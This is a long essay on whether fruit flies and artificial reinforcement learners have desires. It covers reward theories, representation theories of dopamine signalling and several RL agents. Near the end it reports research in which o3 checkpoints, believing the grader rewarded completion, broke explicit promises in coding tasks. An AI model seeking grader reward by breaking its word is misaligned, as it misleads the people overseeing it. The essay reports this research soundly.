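It is also unclear what the fly would desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an owl that desires a vole. Some philosophers think that animals desire objects, such as the vole itself, because animals can't grasp propositions. Others reply that something definite would satisfy the owl, most plausibly eating the vole soon, and that a proposition is just a way to specify it. For a fly, the candidates include touching sugar, swallowing it and gaining energy from it.

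According to the reward theory, a fly desires whatever its reward neurons respond to, so what it desires depends partly on its wiring. Sweet taste and nutrient value activate partly different reward neurons. The fly may therefore have separate desires for sweetness and nutrients, even though an observer would see only a desire for sugar.

### Is learning too cheap a mark of desire?

If desire requires only learning, a creature could desire sunny days without being able to move, enjoy the sun or be bothered by clouds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find this hard to accept. On this view, machines that learn from reward might also have desires.

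In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan defends the theory by distinguishing reward from both action and pleasure. The first argument uses the Weather Watchers, creatures that the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined in 1994. They can't move, but sunshine fills them with hope and storms fill them with fear. Sunshine seems to be a reward for them, although it can't strengthen any disposition to act.

The second argument uses a 1991 study of people addicted to heroin. They pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a dose of morphine they rated as worthless, but would not do so for salt water. Tan concludes that the dose was a reward even though it gave no pleasure.

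These cases do not show that a creature that learns but neither acts nor feels would have desires, as the theory requires. The Weather Watchers cannot act, but they have feelings. The people in the morphine study felt no pleasure from the dose, but they worked hard for it. The case for desire is stronger in the fly than in a creature that only learns, because the fly acts, and its actions change with what it learns. The fly resembles a variant of Radioman that Pober mentions but does not discuss, in which turning on a radio produces the right learning signal and Radioman is otherwise unchanged. Anyone who thinks that this Radioman doesn't want the radios on should have the same doubt about the fly's desires.

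A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that psychologists use "reward" for anything that reinforces behaviour, whereas in ordinary speech a reward is something that people work for or deserve. Schroeder argues that learning theory explains what a reward is, that a reward is getting something one desires, and that learning theory therefore explains desire. This argument moves from the first sense to the second. Both senses often apply to the same event in people, but experiments on flies establish only the psychologists' sense, so calling sugar a reward does not show that the fly desires it.

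The theory does not count every kind of learning as desire. A new odour becomes familiar to the fly through learning in the α′3 compartment. This learning involves dopamine neurons, but it does not reinforce any behaviour that brought the odour about. On this theory, then, the fly does not desire new odours merely because they activate those neurons.

Another response to the objection is to stop looking for a single essential feature of desire. On *holistic* theories, an animal has a desire if it has enough of the typical features, such as tendencies to act, feel pleasure, pay attention and see the thing as good. The fly has the tendency to act and perhaps, to some degree, the tendency to pay attention. Holistic theories rarely specify how much is enough, so they leave the fly as a borderline case.

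### From mammals to insects

Schroeder locates the reward system in particular structures of the mammalian brain, including the ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine in the midbrain. Insects lack these structures. But Pober describes the system by its function, which is to take in representations, compare the reward received with the reward expected, and adjust what the animal has learned. Tan likewise argues that constituting something as a reward should not depend on having one kind of brain. On this view, it would not matter that crickets seem to use octopamine where flies use dopamine.

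The reply works only if insects and mammals have the same kind of learning system at the level that matters. Philosophers who use this method often compare failed cases to jade, a name that turned out to refer to two different minerals. If the fly's learning system differed enough from ours, "desire" might refer to two different things, or apply to only one of them. One possible difference is that the fly's compartments can each learn from a separate signal.

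Schroeder leaves the exact nature of reward to mathematical theories of reinforcement learning, so the case for desire in the fly also depends on whether a reward signal must be a prediction error. If it must, the case rests on unsettled evidence about the fly's dopamine neurons. If any signal that reinforces behaviour is enough, the case is already good. Mammals don't provide a fixed standard either, because, as Pober acknowledges, neuroscientists dispute whether the structures Schroeder named compute reward at all.

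The contested bee experiments of Huang and colleagues offer some support for a shared system, and The Conversation's *Why do we want what we like?* describes them as evidence that honeybees have a system for wanting like that of mammals. Even a close match would not show that the reward theory covers every desire. The review of *In Praise of Desire* suggests that people may also have desires that come from judging what would be best, outside the reward system. If so, the theory would describe one kind of desire, perhaps the only kind a fly could have.

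### Is hunger a desire or a drive?

Schroeder does not treat the desire for food as intrinsic, even though a starved fly seems to be the clearest example of an insect that wants something. He thinks that intrinsic desires are stable, and the desire for food comes and goes with appetite. In his view, the animal intrinsically desires to keep its blood sugar, salt and other quantities near their proper levels, and eating is a means to that. The review of *Three Faces of Desire* objects that a hungry child who reaches for a roll surely wants more than balanced body chemistry.

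In *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, Matthen argues that hunger is a basic desire to eat. His dog eats without knowing that food will restore its energy, so hunger can motivate eating without any further aim. Hunger also guides learning. For example, a hungry traveller who finds delicious food in an obscure street is more likely to go back there. For rats and people, the reward seems to be the food itself rather than the return to energy balance, which would come only after digestion. Matthen adds that hunger does not simply signal low energy, since people also get hungry at their usual mealtimes and when they smell good food.

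By contrast, Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, treats hunger as a basic drive, which influences action differently from a desire. His evidence is *incentive learning*, in which an animal has to discover what an outcome is worth to it in a new state. For example, Heyes and Dickinson described rats that had to consume sucrose solution while thirsty before thirst affected their work for it. In Matthen's summary, hunger changes what the animal finds rewarding, and so affects its actions only indirectly.

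Some of the fly evidence fits Butlin's view. Hunger strengthens the reward neurons' response to sugar, as one would expect if hunger changes how rewarding sugar is. But hunger also lets a fly act on an existing sugar memory at once, without tasting sugar again. This does not refute Butlin, even though it looks like a direct influence on behaviour, because his argument concerns learned actions and approach to a trained odour is a conditioned response. A new bodily need can also change conditioned responses immediately in rats, as it did when salt-deprived rats approached the salt lever.

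A fly in the flight device could provide a fairer test. If it learned while hungry to turn for sugar, and then ate other food until full, Butlin's view predicts that it would keep turning until it had tasted sugar while full. If it immediately turned less, hunger would seem to control the action directly.

The evidence from the fly's reward neurons is split between Schroeder and Matthen. The neurons respond to sweetness before digestion, so the reward can't consist only of restored balance. Their response to nutrient value is closer to what Schroeder has in mind. Matthen's account also goes beyond learning and motivation, because he identifies hunger with a feeling, and none of these experiments shows whether a starved fly feels anything.

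## Whether dopamine signals describe or command

Unlike a belief that sugar is near, a desire for sugar can't be false, but it can go unfulfilled. The reward theory identifies desire with a way of learning, so it leaves open whether anything in the fly's mushroom body has content that can go unfulfilled. The dopamine that follows sugar might describe what has just happened, direct the synapses to change, or do both.

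### Direction of fit

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper can use the same grocery list as a guide to what to buy or as a record of what is already in the bag. If the list and the bag don't match, the fault lies with the bag in the first case and with the list in the second. Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. In the terms of *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, descriptive content has a mind-to-world direction of fit, because the mind should match the world, while directive content has a world-to-mind direction of fit.

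Millikan defines directive and descriptive content by biological function. A representation is directive if its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it so that they bring about a certain condition. Desires have this function even if most are never satisfied, just as the eyeblink reflex has the function of protecting the eye even though many blinks are unnecessary. A representation is descriptive if a certain condition has to hold for the mechanisms that use it to succeed in the normal way. A belief that there is an umbrella in the closet helps someone stay dry only if the umbrella is there.

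Some signals both describe and direct, and Millikan names them *pushmi-pullyu* representations after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food, she gives a call that brings her chicks to eat. The call directs the chicks to come, and it also describes food as being there, since coming helps them only if there is food. The chicks need not infer what to do from a belief about food and a desire to eat. Millikan therefore considers such signals more primitive than beliefs and desires. An animal can use purely descriptive or purely directive representations only if it can combine the two kinds.

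Artiga objects in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that theories like Millikan's imply that every representation is both a description and a command. On such theories, even a belief has to help produce some behaviour, so it would always carry an instruction to perform one of the many behaviours it might lead to. One reply is that such a vague instruction does nothing to explain the animal's success, so there is no reason to attribute it.

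Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) explain in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that reinforcement learning normally separates description from direction. The state describes the situation, and the reward function determines what is desirable. They argue that in animals both arise together from goals. For example, a rat that cares only about reaching food can treat two routes as the same if both are equally likely to lead to it. The fly's Kenyon cells fit the standard separation better, since their activity mainly reflects which odour is present. Any mixing of description and direction is more likely to begin with the dopamine signal and the synapses it changes.

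### How use determines content

In 2018 the philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed a test based on how a signal helps a system perform its *task functions*. In the definition Egan quotes, a task function is an output that the system produces robustly and that was either intended by a designer or stabilised by evolution, learning or its contribution to the organism's survival. Reaching food is a plausible task function for a fly.

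On Shea's test, a signal has directive content if it helps the animal by making some condition come about. It has descriptive content if it helps because the condition holds anyway, or probably will when the animal acts. A signal can have both kinds of content if the animal uses it in two ways. For example, a motor command raises a person's arm, and other parts of the brain use the same command to tense muscles in the legs and trunk, which keeps the person balanced before any feedback from the arm arrives. The command has directive content because it makes the arm rise, and descriptive content because the balancing muscles rely on the arm being about to rise.

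Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, sets a stricter standard for directive content. A directive representation must be able to bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. A honeybee's waggle dance qualifies because the bees that follow it adjust their flight to the wind to reach the food. A state that always produces its result in the same way is only a *trigger*. For example, a spinal motor neuron makes a muscle contract when it fires, but it does not represent the command to contract.

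### Dopamine, synapses and output neurons

Each stage of the fly's learning about odour A has a possible descriptive reading and a possible directive one:

| | Descriptive reading | False if | Directive reading | Unfulfilled if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine from reward neurons | Sugar is here | There is no sugar | Weaken the synapses of Kenyon cells that have just fired | The synapses do not weaken |
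| Weakened synapses for A | Sugar comes with A | Sugar no longer comes with A | Avoid A less | The fly avoids A as much as before |
| Activity of an avoidance neuron | This odour is bad | The odour is harmless | Move away | The fly stays |

On Shea's test, dopamine signals are best read as both describing and commanding, because weakening the synapses helps the fly find food only if sugar really did come with the odour. Experiments can also separate the description from the command. When light activates the reward neurons in place of sugar, the description is false but the synapses still weaken. In a fly without the DopR1 receptor, which contributes to this weakening, real sugar would make the description true, but the command would be at least partly unfulfilled.

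On Ward's stricter standard, dopamine looks more like a trigger, because it acts on the synapses through fixed chemical pathways. The same burst can strengthen synapses instead of weakening them if it comes before the odour, but that is a different outcome, not another way to reach the same one. A defender of directive content could say that the outcome is the fly's later approach to the odour, which the fly can make through many different movements. But dopamine does not select those movements, so the flexibility belongs to the circuits that steer the fly.

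On the combined reading, the weakened synapses represent that sugar comes with A and also direct the fly to avoid A less. Extinction is a problem for the descriptive half of this reading. When a fly learns that A no longer brings shock, the original change remains and a second change opposes it. If each change described what A brings now, the two descriptions would contradict each other. Two opposing instructions are less puzzling, since an animal can have reasons both to approach and to retreat. But the descriptions could instead be about the past, and then both could be true, since A could have come with shock at first and without it later.

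The directive reading is strongest for output neurons, because they influence behaviour most directly. To apply Ward's standard, researchers could activate an avoidance neuron in a fly facing the source of an odour and in one facing away. If the first fly turns round and the second walks straight on, the same activity achieves the same outcome through different movements. If both flies make the same turn, the activity only triggers a fixed movement.

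Output neurons send feedback to dopamine neurons, so the output neurons' activity may have a second use, as the motor command does. In the prediction-error models, the activity that steers the fly also supplies the prediction that the circuit compares with the reward. The avoidance neuron would then both direct the fly to leave and help to describe how much reward to expect. If the reward differed from the prediction, the description would be false, and the next dopamine signal would correct it.

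### Does a prediction error represent the fly's expectations?

Shea (2012), in *Reward prediction error signals are meta-representational*, argues that a reward prediction error represents something about the content of another representation. A 2014 commentary with the same title illustrates the idea with a price tag. Remarking that the price is higher than last week is *metarepresentation* because it describes the tag's content, but remarking that a dot-matrix printer produced the tag is not, because it describes only the tag's form.

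The argument has three steps:

1. The learner has an estimate of the reward it will receive on average, and this estimate can be wrong.
2. A prediction error is correct only if the reward differs from that estimate by the amount signalled.
3. Its correctness therefore depends on the content of the estimate, which is enough to make it a metarepresentation.

If the fly expects 4 units of reward and receives 6, a dopamine signal of +2 correctly represents the difference. If random activity in the neuron raises the signal to +5, the signal misrepresents that difference. Shea holds that the signal also has directive content, an instruction to raise or lower the estimate in proportion to the error. He therefore counts it as a pushmi-pullyu signal, one that both describes and directs. The signal can have both kinds of content even if the animal has no concept of an estimate or an error.

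A deflationary reply tries to explain the signal without metarepresentation. Shea considers this strategy in connection with Proust's and Carruthers's work on metacognitive feelings, such as the feeling of being unsure. In the simplest version for dopamine, the signal is about the world and represents the reward as better than usual. But suppose odour A always brings 6 units of reward, and a fly initially expects 2 and corrects half the error each time. Its first three signals are +4, +2 and +1. The reward was never better than usual for A, yet each signal was the right one for improving the fly's estimate.

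A better deflationary reply is that the signal compares the latest reward with the fly's own past rewards. In the simplest models, the fly's estimate is a weighted average of those rewards, so comparing the latest reward with either one usually gives the same result. Forgetting can make the results differ. Suppose two flies have the same history with A and both have learned to expect 6 units. One rests, while the other keeps walking and forgets until its estimate is 3. If both then receive 6 units, the resting fly's signal is 0 and the walking fly's is +3. The signals differ because the flies now expect different amounts, and +3 is the correction the walking fly's estimate needs.

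A sceptic could still deny that the signal represents anything, because a circuit can subtract one quantity from another and adjust a synapse without representing the comparison. Shea's approach answers this objection only if the signal's content helps to explain the fly's success or failure. In a reply to critics, Shea relies on cases in which misrepresentation explains failure. For dopamine, such a case would be a fly that overvalued an odour because noise had made its error signals too large. But someone who knew every synaptic change could explain the same failure mechanically, so the argument persuades only those who already accept that content can explain behaviour.

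If dopamine in flies signals only reward, Shea's argument does not apply. The signal would then be correct whenever there was sugar, whatever the fly expected. It might still carry an instruction to weaken certain synapses, but that instruction would concern the form of a representation, as the remark about the printer does.

The answer differs between models of the fly. In the first version of Bennett and colleagues' model, only the difference between the reward and punishment neurons' signals carries the full prediction error, so any metarepresentation would belong to the pair. Dopamine has clearer directive content in the model where it sets a target for an output neuron's activity, because the instruction is fulfilled when the neuron reaches the target. In that model, the comparison between target and activity happens at the synapse rather than in the dopamine signal.

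### Sweet sugars without food value

Sugars that taste sweet but provide no energy can help test what the dopamine signal represents, because sweetness and food value act through partly different dopamine neurons. *Sweet Taste and Nutrient Value Subdivide Rewarding Dopaminergic Neurons in Drosophila* reports that blocking a group of neurons, including about 55 reward neurons that seem to convey sweetness, weakened flies' short-term memory of sucrose but not their memory a day later.

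Hunger also affected the two kinds of memory differently. Activating the sweet-taste neurons during an odour created a short-term memory in both fed and hungry flies, but activating neurons that can create day-long memories generally worked only in hungry flies. One very broad group of neurons was an exception, perhaps because it included neurons for rewards other than food.

Musso, Lampin-Saint-Amaux and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ingestion of artificial sweeteners leads to caloric frustration memory in Drosophila* that flies learn to discount a sweet taste that brings no energy. The researchers gave starved flies L-glucose for one minute. L-glucose is the mirror image of ordinary D-glucose and tastes similar, but flies can't use it for energy. A day later, they paired an odour with L-glucose, and these flies remembered the odour less well than flies that had not tasted the sugar before.

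Several controls indicated that the missing energy was responsible. An earlier meal of D-glucose had no such effect unless the researchers added phlorizin, a drug that stops glucose from leaving the gut. Mixing the L-glucose with sorbitol, which is nutritious but tasteless to flies, prevented the discount. The flies still extended the proboscis to L-glucose as usual, so they could still taste it. The discount was also specific to L-glucose, since flies that had eaten it still learned normally about an odour paired with arabinose, another sweet sugar without food value.

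Whether the first dopamine signal was false depends on what it represented. If it represented sweetness, it was true, and was unhelpful only because sweetness was a poor guide to food. If it represented energy, it was false. If it only directed the synapses to change, it was neither true nor false. Millikan (2002), in *A theory of representation to complement TEC*, argues that even the most primitive representations are mostly of distant conditions rather than of the stimulation that signals them. This general view favours energy over sweetness. But the fly has separate neurons for nutrient value, so the sweet-taste neurons could do their job by representing sweetness alone.

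The recordings by Musso and colleagues count against the possibility that dopamine neurons purely report sweetness. After the flies had learned to discount L-glucose, dopamine neurons that respond to sugar responded less to it, although it was as sweet as before. The neurons also responded less to D-glucose, which tastes similar but does provide energy. If their activity represents energy, the flies had stopped overestimating the energy in L-glucose but had begun to underestimate the energy in D-glucose.

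If the dopamine signal describes something, its most plausible content is that energy will follow this taste, not that this sugar contains energy. When Musso and colleagues gave flies nutritious food within minutes of the L-glucose, the flies did not learn to discount it. The L-glucose still supplied no energy, but energy had followed the sweet taste. On this reading, the first signal is false when no food follows, and the flies' later learning corrects it. But a purely directive reading remains possible, because the flies might only have weakened an instruction that had brought no energy.

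The method could also replace poisoning in the devaluation test that uses two odours and two foods. The foods would be D-glucose and another nutritious sugar that tastes different. A meal of D-glucose with phlorizin would lower the value of D-glucose without making the fly ill.

### Learning facts that have no value

Dopamine also helps mammals learn associations between events that bring no reward. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes a role beyond reward learning as a more recent proposal. Thorsten Kahnt and Geoffrey Schoenbaum reviewed evidence for this role from rats and people in 2025.

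In a 2017 experiment from Schoenbaum's laboratory, rats first learned that one neutral cue came before another, X. The researchers then added a new cue to the first. Rats normally learn little about the new cue because X is already predictable, as in blocking. But when the researchers used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons as X began, the rats did learn that the new cue came before X, even though no food was present. To test this, the researchers later paired X with food, and the rats then looked for food when they encountered the new cue.

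The evidence in people is less direct because it comes from brain scans that do not measure dopamine itself. Kahnt's laboratory scanned volunteers who expected one food odour and received another that they liked equally. Activity in the midbrain, where many dopamine neurons lie, reflected the mismatch even though the value was the same.

If a dopamine signal can teach a rat that one neutral cue follows another, the signal need not mean that something good has happened. It could mean that a prediction was wrong and also carry an instruction to revise it. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, discuss a related experiment, which found that dopamine drives learning through a reward prediction error and not simply by making the reward seem more valuable. This supports the idea that the signal corrects predictions, although the predictions in that experiment concern reward.

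Learning that one neutral cue follows another does not make either cue a reward, so on the reward theory such learning is not a desire, and neither is a fly's growing familiarity with an odour. To test whether dopamine ever causes flies to learn that one neutral cue predicts another, researchers could repeat the rat experiment in flies, using odours as the cues and activating different dopamine neurons in turn.

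### Why directive content may not be enough

A desire needs directive content because it has to be a state that the world can fulfil. Suppose a fly had a state that represented sugar ahead but had no role in bringing the fly to sugar. That state would be at most a belief, because it could be true or false but finding sugar would not fulfil it.

But many directive states are not desires. The dopamine signal's instruction to weaken synapses is fulfilled as soon as they weaken, even if the fly never finds sugar again, whereas a desire for sugar is fulfilled only when the fly gets sugar. The instruction is therefore not a desire for sugar, although it may help to create or maintain one.

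An output neuron's instruction to approach or retreat is closer to a desire, but it may specify only movements and not the goal they serve. Shea's theory allows separate directive representations for a goal, such as getting sugar, and for the movements that achieve it. A fly that represented only the movements would be like a driver who follows each direction without knowing the destination. To show that the fly also represents the goal, researchers would need to find neural activity that leads it to sugar by different routes and that changes when a different food becomes the goal.

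Another difficulty is that pushmi-pullyu signals may guide behaviour as desires do without being desires. Millikan regards beliefs and desires as more specialised states that probably evolved later. If a trained fly has only a combined signal that both represents where food is and directs the fly there, it has no separate goal to combine with new facts. Hunger and thirst provide some separation between goals and facts, since they change which memories the fly acts on. But they could do this by strengthening or weakening combined signals, as in the model with separate stored values for food and water.

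Conditioned reinforcement could provide evidence of a more flexible goal. Rats that have seen a light accompany food will later learn actions that turn on the light, even without food. Researchers could run a similar test in the flight device by first training a fly with odour A and sugar, then making A appear whenever the fly, while hungry, tried to turn left. If the fly learned to turn left, that would be stronger evidence of directive content about A than approach to A, because the fly would be working to produce A. However, it could still have learned to turn without representing A as the result.

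## Whether artificial reinforcement learners have desires

People use "reward" loosely for several parts of a reinforcement-learning system, not all of which belong to the agent. This complicates the question of whether an artificial agent has desires, even though programmers write its learning rule, while neuroscientists have to infer a fly's from experiments.

### Reward function, reward signal, value function and policy

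Suppose programmers train an agent to find sugar in a simulated maze. The *reward function* is a rule in the training code, such as "1 for touching sugar, otherwise 0". The *reward signal* is the number this rule produces at each step. The agent uses these numbers to learn a value function, a policy or both.

| | Could it be the agent's desire? | After training stops |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | No, it records what the programmers want the agent to do | Programmers can delete it without changing the agent's behaviour |
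| Reward signal | Only as part of one, if the agent's own representation of sugar helps to produce it | Usually stops, or no longer changes the agent |
| Value function | Yes, on Pober's version of the reward theory, if it drives a learning signal and concerns a particular reward | Stays if the agent uses it to choose actions |
| Policy | Yes, on the simple action theory | Stays |

Whether the value function survives depends on the algorithm. In *Q-learning*, the agent stores a value for each action in each state and normally picks the action with the highest value. After each action, it corrects the stored value by a fraction of this error:

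R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

This is the temporal-difference error again, but with values for actions instead of states. Q(s, a) is the stored value of the action just taken, and Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new state.

Suppose that turning right at the first junction brings a reward of 1 and ends the run. Turning left brings nothing, but leads to a second junction where going straight brings 10. All the values start at 0, γ is 0.9 and the agent corrects half of each error. Its first trip to the left raises the value of going straight to 5. On the second trip, the error at the first junction is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of turning left rises to 2.25, which is already more than turning right can bring.

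If the programmers now stop training and delete the reward function, the agent still turns left, because its stored values haven't changed. An *actor-critic* system has two parts. The critic learns the value of each state and calculates the errors, and the actor uses those errors to learn a policy. After training, the actor can run alone, so the agent can behave exactly as before without a value function.

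### Agency, goals and acting for reasons

Agency is a weaker requirement than desire. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defines agency by comparing reinforcement learners with AlexNet, an image classifier. During training, AlexNet labels a picture and then receives the correct label, but its answer doesn't affect which picture comes next. A Q-learner's actions affect what it encounters next. Its learning rule takes this into account, which is how the agent in the maze learned to give up an immediate reward.

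Butlin counts a system as an agent if it has learned to produce outputs because of their *instrumental value*, which is their contribution to reward over a series of steps. All and only such systems have goals in his sense, but he adds that this doesn't make their behaviour goal-directed in the psychologists' sense.

Standard odour training can't show that a fly meets this definition. The flight device is a better test because there the fly's behaviour affects what happens next.

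On Butlin's definition, whether a system is an agent depends on its history. If programmers freeze a policy after training, the system is still an agent, because its past learning still explains what it does. But if they train a second network to copy the first one's moves, the copy is not an agent, even if it behaves identically in every maze. This is hard to accept if agency is meant to describe how a system works now. Butlin defends it by comparing agency to biological function, which on a mainstream view also depends on history.

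*Discovering Agents* instead defines agents as systems that act for reasons, and so would adapt if their actions had different effects. In its example, a mouse on ice adapts its policy to how slippery the ice is and where the cheese tends to be. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to adapt. A frozen policy is a difficult case for this definition because it may adapt to new conditions only if programmers retrain it.

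Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that agents that use a model to search ahead can also do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. R-Max, an algorithm he describes in the earlier paper, works this way. It keeps one table of where each action leads and another of the reward in each state. To choose an action, it works through every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first step of the best one.

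Search alone doesn't seem to be enough for desire. Radioman turns on radios without seeing any point in it. If he got a map of every radio in the city and planned the shortest route between them, he would become more efficient, but he still wouldn't want the radios on.

Butlin draws a similar distinction in a 2024 paper on language agents, which are programs that let a language model act over time. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides, he argues that representing a goal is not the same as desiring it, and that standard reinforcement learners have goals only implicitly, through their reward signals. He proposes two further conditions for desire:

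- The system must choose actions through practical reasoning, a process that succeeds or fails according to whether the actions serve its objectives.
- It must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together, for example by learning them all from a common reward signal.

The second condition may describe typical adult human desires rather than desire in general. A newborn baby seems to want milk before it has had any chance to revise its desires.

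### The reward-theory argument for machines

Tan applies the reward theory to actor-critic systems and is more willing to attribute desires to them. Tan argues that these systems produce learning signals and, on a plausible theory of how states get their content, can represent things as rewards. According to the reward theory, that is enough for desire.

It is more doubtful that artificial reinforcement learners represent things as rewards. In the usual design, the training code checks whether the agent has touched the sugar and, if so, sends it a reward of 1. The agent's own representation of sugar, if it has one, plays no part in producing that number. In a fly, by contrast, the neurons that detect sugar and trigger dopamine are part of the animal.

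Tan could reply that the critic belongs to the agent, and that its value estimates help produce the error signal. This reply suits Pober's theory, which identifies desire with expected reward, better than the original theory. But if programmers discard the critic after training, the reward theory oddly implies that the agent loses its desires, even though it still heads straight for the sugar.

### Intent without planning, and desires in planning agents

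Alternatively, a model-free agent may be able to intend a result without planning how to reach it. People often act intentionally without deliberating, although intention seems to require some planning and an understanding of cause and effect. For example, an experienced driver who brakes for a child means to avoid the child, even though she has no time to compare options. A learned response might similarly count as intentional if it reliably produces the result that reward reinforced.

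However, the driver knows what braking does. The agent in the maze has only the number 2.25 for turning left, which would be the same if the second junction led to an equal reward of water. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) argues that even agency requires the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently, which this agent cannot do.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes treats a model-based agent's learned value function as its desires. He prefers "desires" to "goals" because desires can conflict, as when someone wants both to start the day early and to stay in bed.

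Byrnes divides the agent into two parts. One understands the world, makes plans and chooses the plan it values most. The other is a simple updating process that adjusts those values whenever the reward differs from what the first part expected. If an unexpected reward arrives while the agent is attending to an odour and some sugar, the update may make both more desirable. The agent therefore comes to want things in the world. It wants the reward signal itself only if it has a concept of that signal and the updating process happens to give that concept some of the credit.

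This account may count too many things as desires. Byrnes counts as a desire anything that leads an agent considering two available options to choose one over the other. He accepts that this makes it true almost by definition that people always do what they most desire. Someone who keeps a painful promise only because she thinks it right would be acting on her strongest desire, and a chess program would desire the positions its scoring rule favours.

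### A devaluation test for three agents

*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* reports that the standard reinforcement learning textbook compares model-based learning to goal-directed behaviour and model-free learning to habit. If the match were exact, outcome devaluation would show whether an agent was a model-based or model-free learner.

Suppose three agents can each press a left lever for food or a right lever for water. The value of food equals the agent's hunger level, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the value of water is always 0.4. After training, the programmers reduce hunger to 0, disconnect both levers and let each agent choose a lever.

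The first agent trains only at a hunger of 1 and stores one value for each lever, 1 for left and 0.4 for right. It has no input for its hunger level, so when its hunger falls to 0, the stored values stay the same and it still presses left.

The second agent stores what each lever delivers. At the test, it looks up the current value of each outcome (0 for food and 0.4 for water) and presses the right-hand lever, which delivers water.

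The third agent receives its hunger level as an input and learns a formula in which the value of pressing left is w × hunger. It trains at many hunger levels between 0.5 and 1. Food is worth exactly as much as the agent's hunger, so each correction moves w towards 1. When hunger falls to 0, the formula gives left a value of 1 × 0 = 0, so this agent also presses right, although left was always the better choice during training. It does this without storing what either lever delivers and without looking ahead.

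The second and third agents both pass, so passing doesn't reveal how an agent does it. Illness can distinguish these two. Suppose the agents are fully hungry again, and food eaten away from the levers makes them ill, so that its worth falls to −1. The second agent records the new worth of food, but the third has no input for it. The table shows each agent's choice, with the values of left and right in brackets:

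| Agent | Hungry | Full | Hungry, after illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored action values | Left (1, 0.4) | Left (1, 0.4) | Left (1, 0.4) |
| Searches a model | Left (1, 0.4) | Right (0, 0.4) | Right (−1, 0.4) |
| Trained across hunger levels | Left (1, 0.4) | Right (0, 0.4) | Left (1, 0.4) |

Broader training could remove this difference too. If the third agent had a memory and trained in thousands of worlds where various foods caused illness, it might learn to avoid any lever that had delivered the harmful food. The same caution applies to flies, whose ancestors lived through both hunger and plenty. Evolution could have given them an appropriate response to a full stomach, much as varied training did for the third agent.

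### Planning inside a model-free agent

Researchers can examine an artificial agent's internal computations to find out how it chooses. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has no built-in model of the game, but its network performs three rounds of computation before each move.

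Bush and colleagues require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. To look for plans, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's activity. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were much more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the board alone.

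Together, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation.

The researchers then altered the plans directly. They built levels where the agent normally took the shorter of two routes, and added patterns representing the longer route to the network's activity. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent took the longer route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random patterns. In other levels, it pushed a box along the longer route in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random patterns.

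These interventions are strong evidence that the plans guide the agent's behaviour. There is weaker evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, mainly examples in which it abandons a blocked route or finds a better one. The network's layout matches the grid square by square, which may make planning easier to learn. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another game and another type of network, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

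"Model-free" therefore describes how an agent learns, and a network trained this way may still plan. Likewise, a simple learning rule in the mushroom body would not rule out planning elsewhere in the fly's brain. But planning is not enough to show desire. The Sokoban experiments did not test whether the agent would leave a target alone if filling it no longer brought a reward.

### Do language models represent reward or value?

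Companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often with an automated *grader* that scores the model's answers. A model could learn to give good answers without representing the grader, or it could learn to work out which answers the grader will score highly.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

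For a late version of the model, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the average influence of the grader's supposed preferences also tended to grow during training. Comparisons between other parties, such as users and developers, changed much less.

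This resembles a devaluation experiment, because it changes what the model believes about an outcome and then tests whether the model's behaviour changes. It is much better evidence than a high score that the model represents what the grader rewards, since a model can get high reward without representing reward at all.

The experiment doesn't show that the model wants reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately include models that seek a grader's approval only as a means to something else. The third agent in the lever example also illustrates a simpler explanation. After training with many graders, the model may have learned a general rule of doing whatever the grader seems to prefer, without valuing the result.

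Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a representation of value inside language models, including some trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematical problems. Value here is the probability that the model will eventually answer correctly. They found that less than 1% of the units in a layer were enough to predict this probability, and called those units value neurons. The activity of other units, which they called dopamine neurons, followed unexpected rises and falls in the probability as the model reasoned.

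When Xu and colleagues silenced the top 1% of value neurons in one layer at a time, a model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Silencing random units made almost no difference. Silencing the value neurons had little effect on factual recall in the one layer where they tested it. They call these results preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with units that have unusually large activity.

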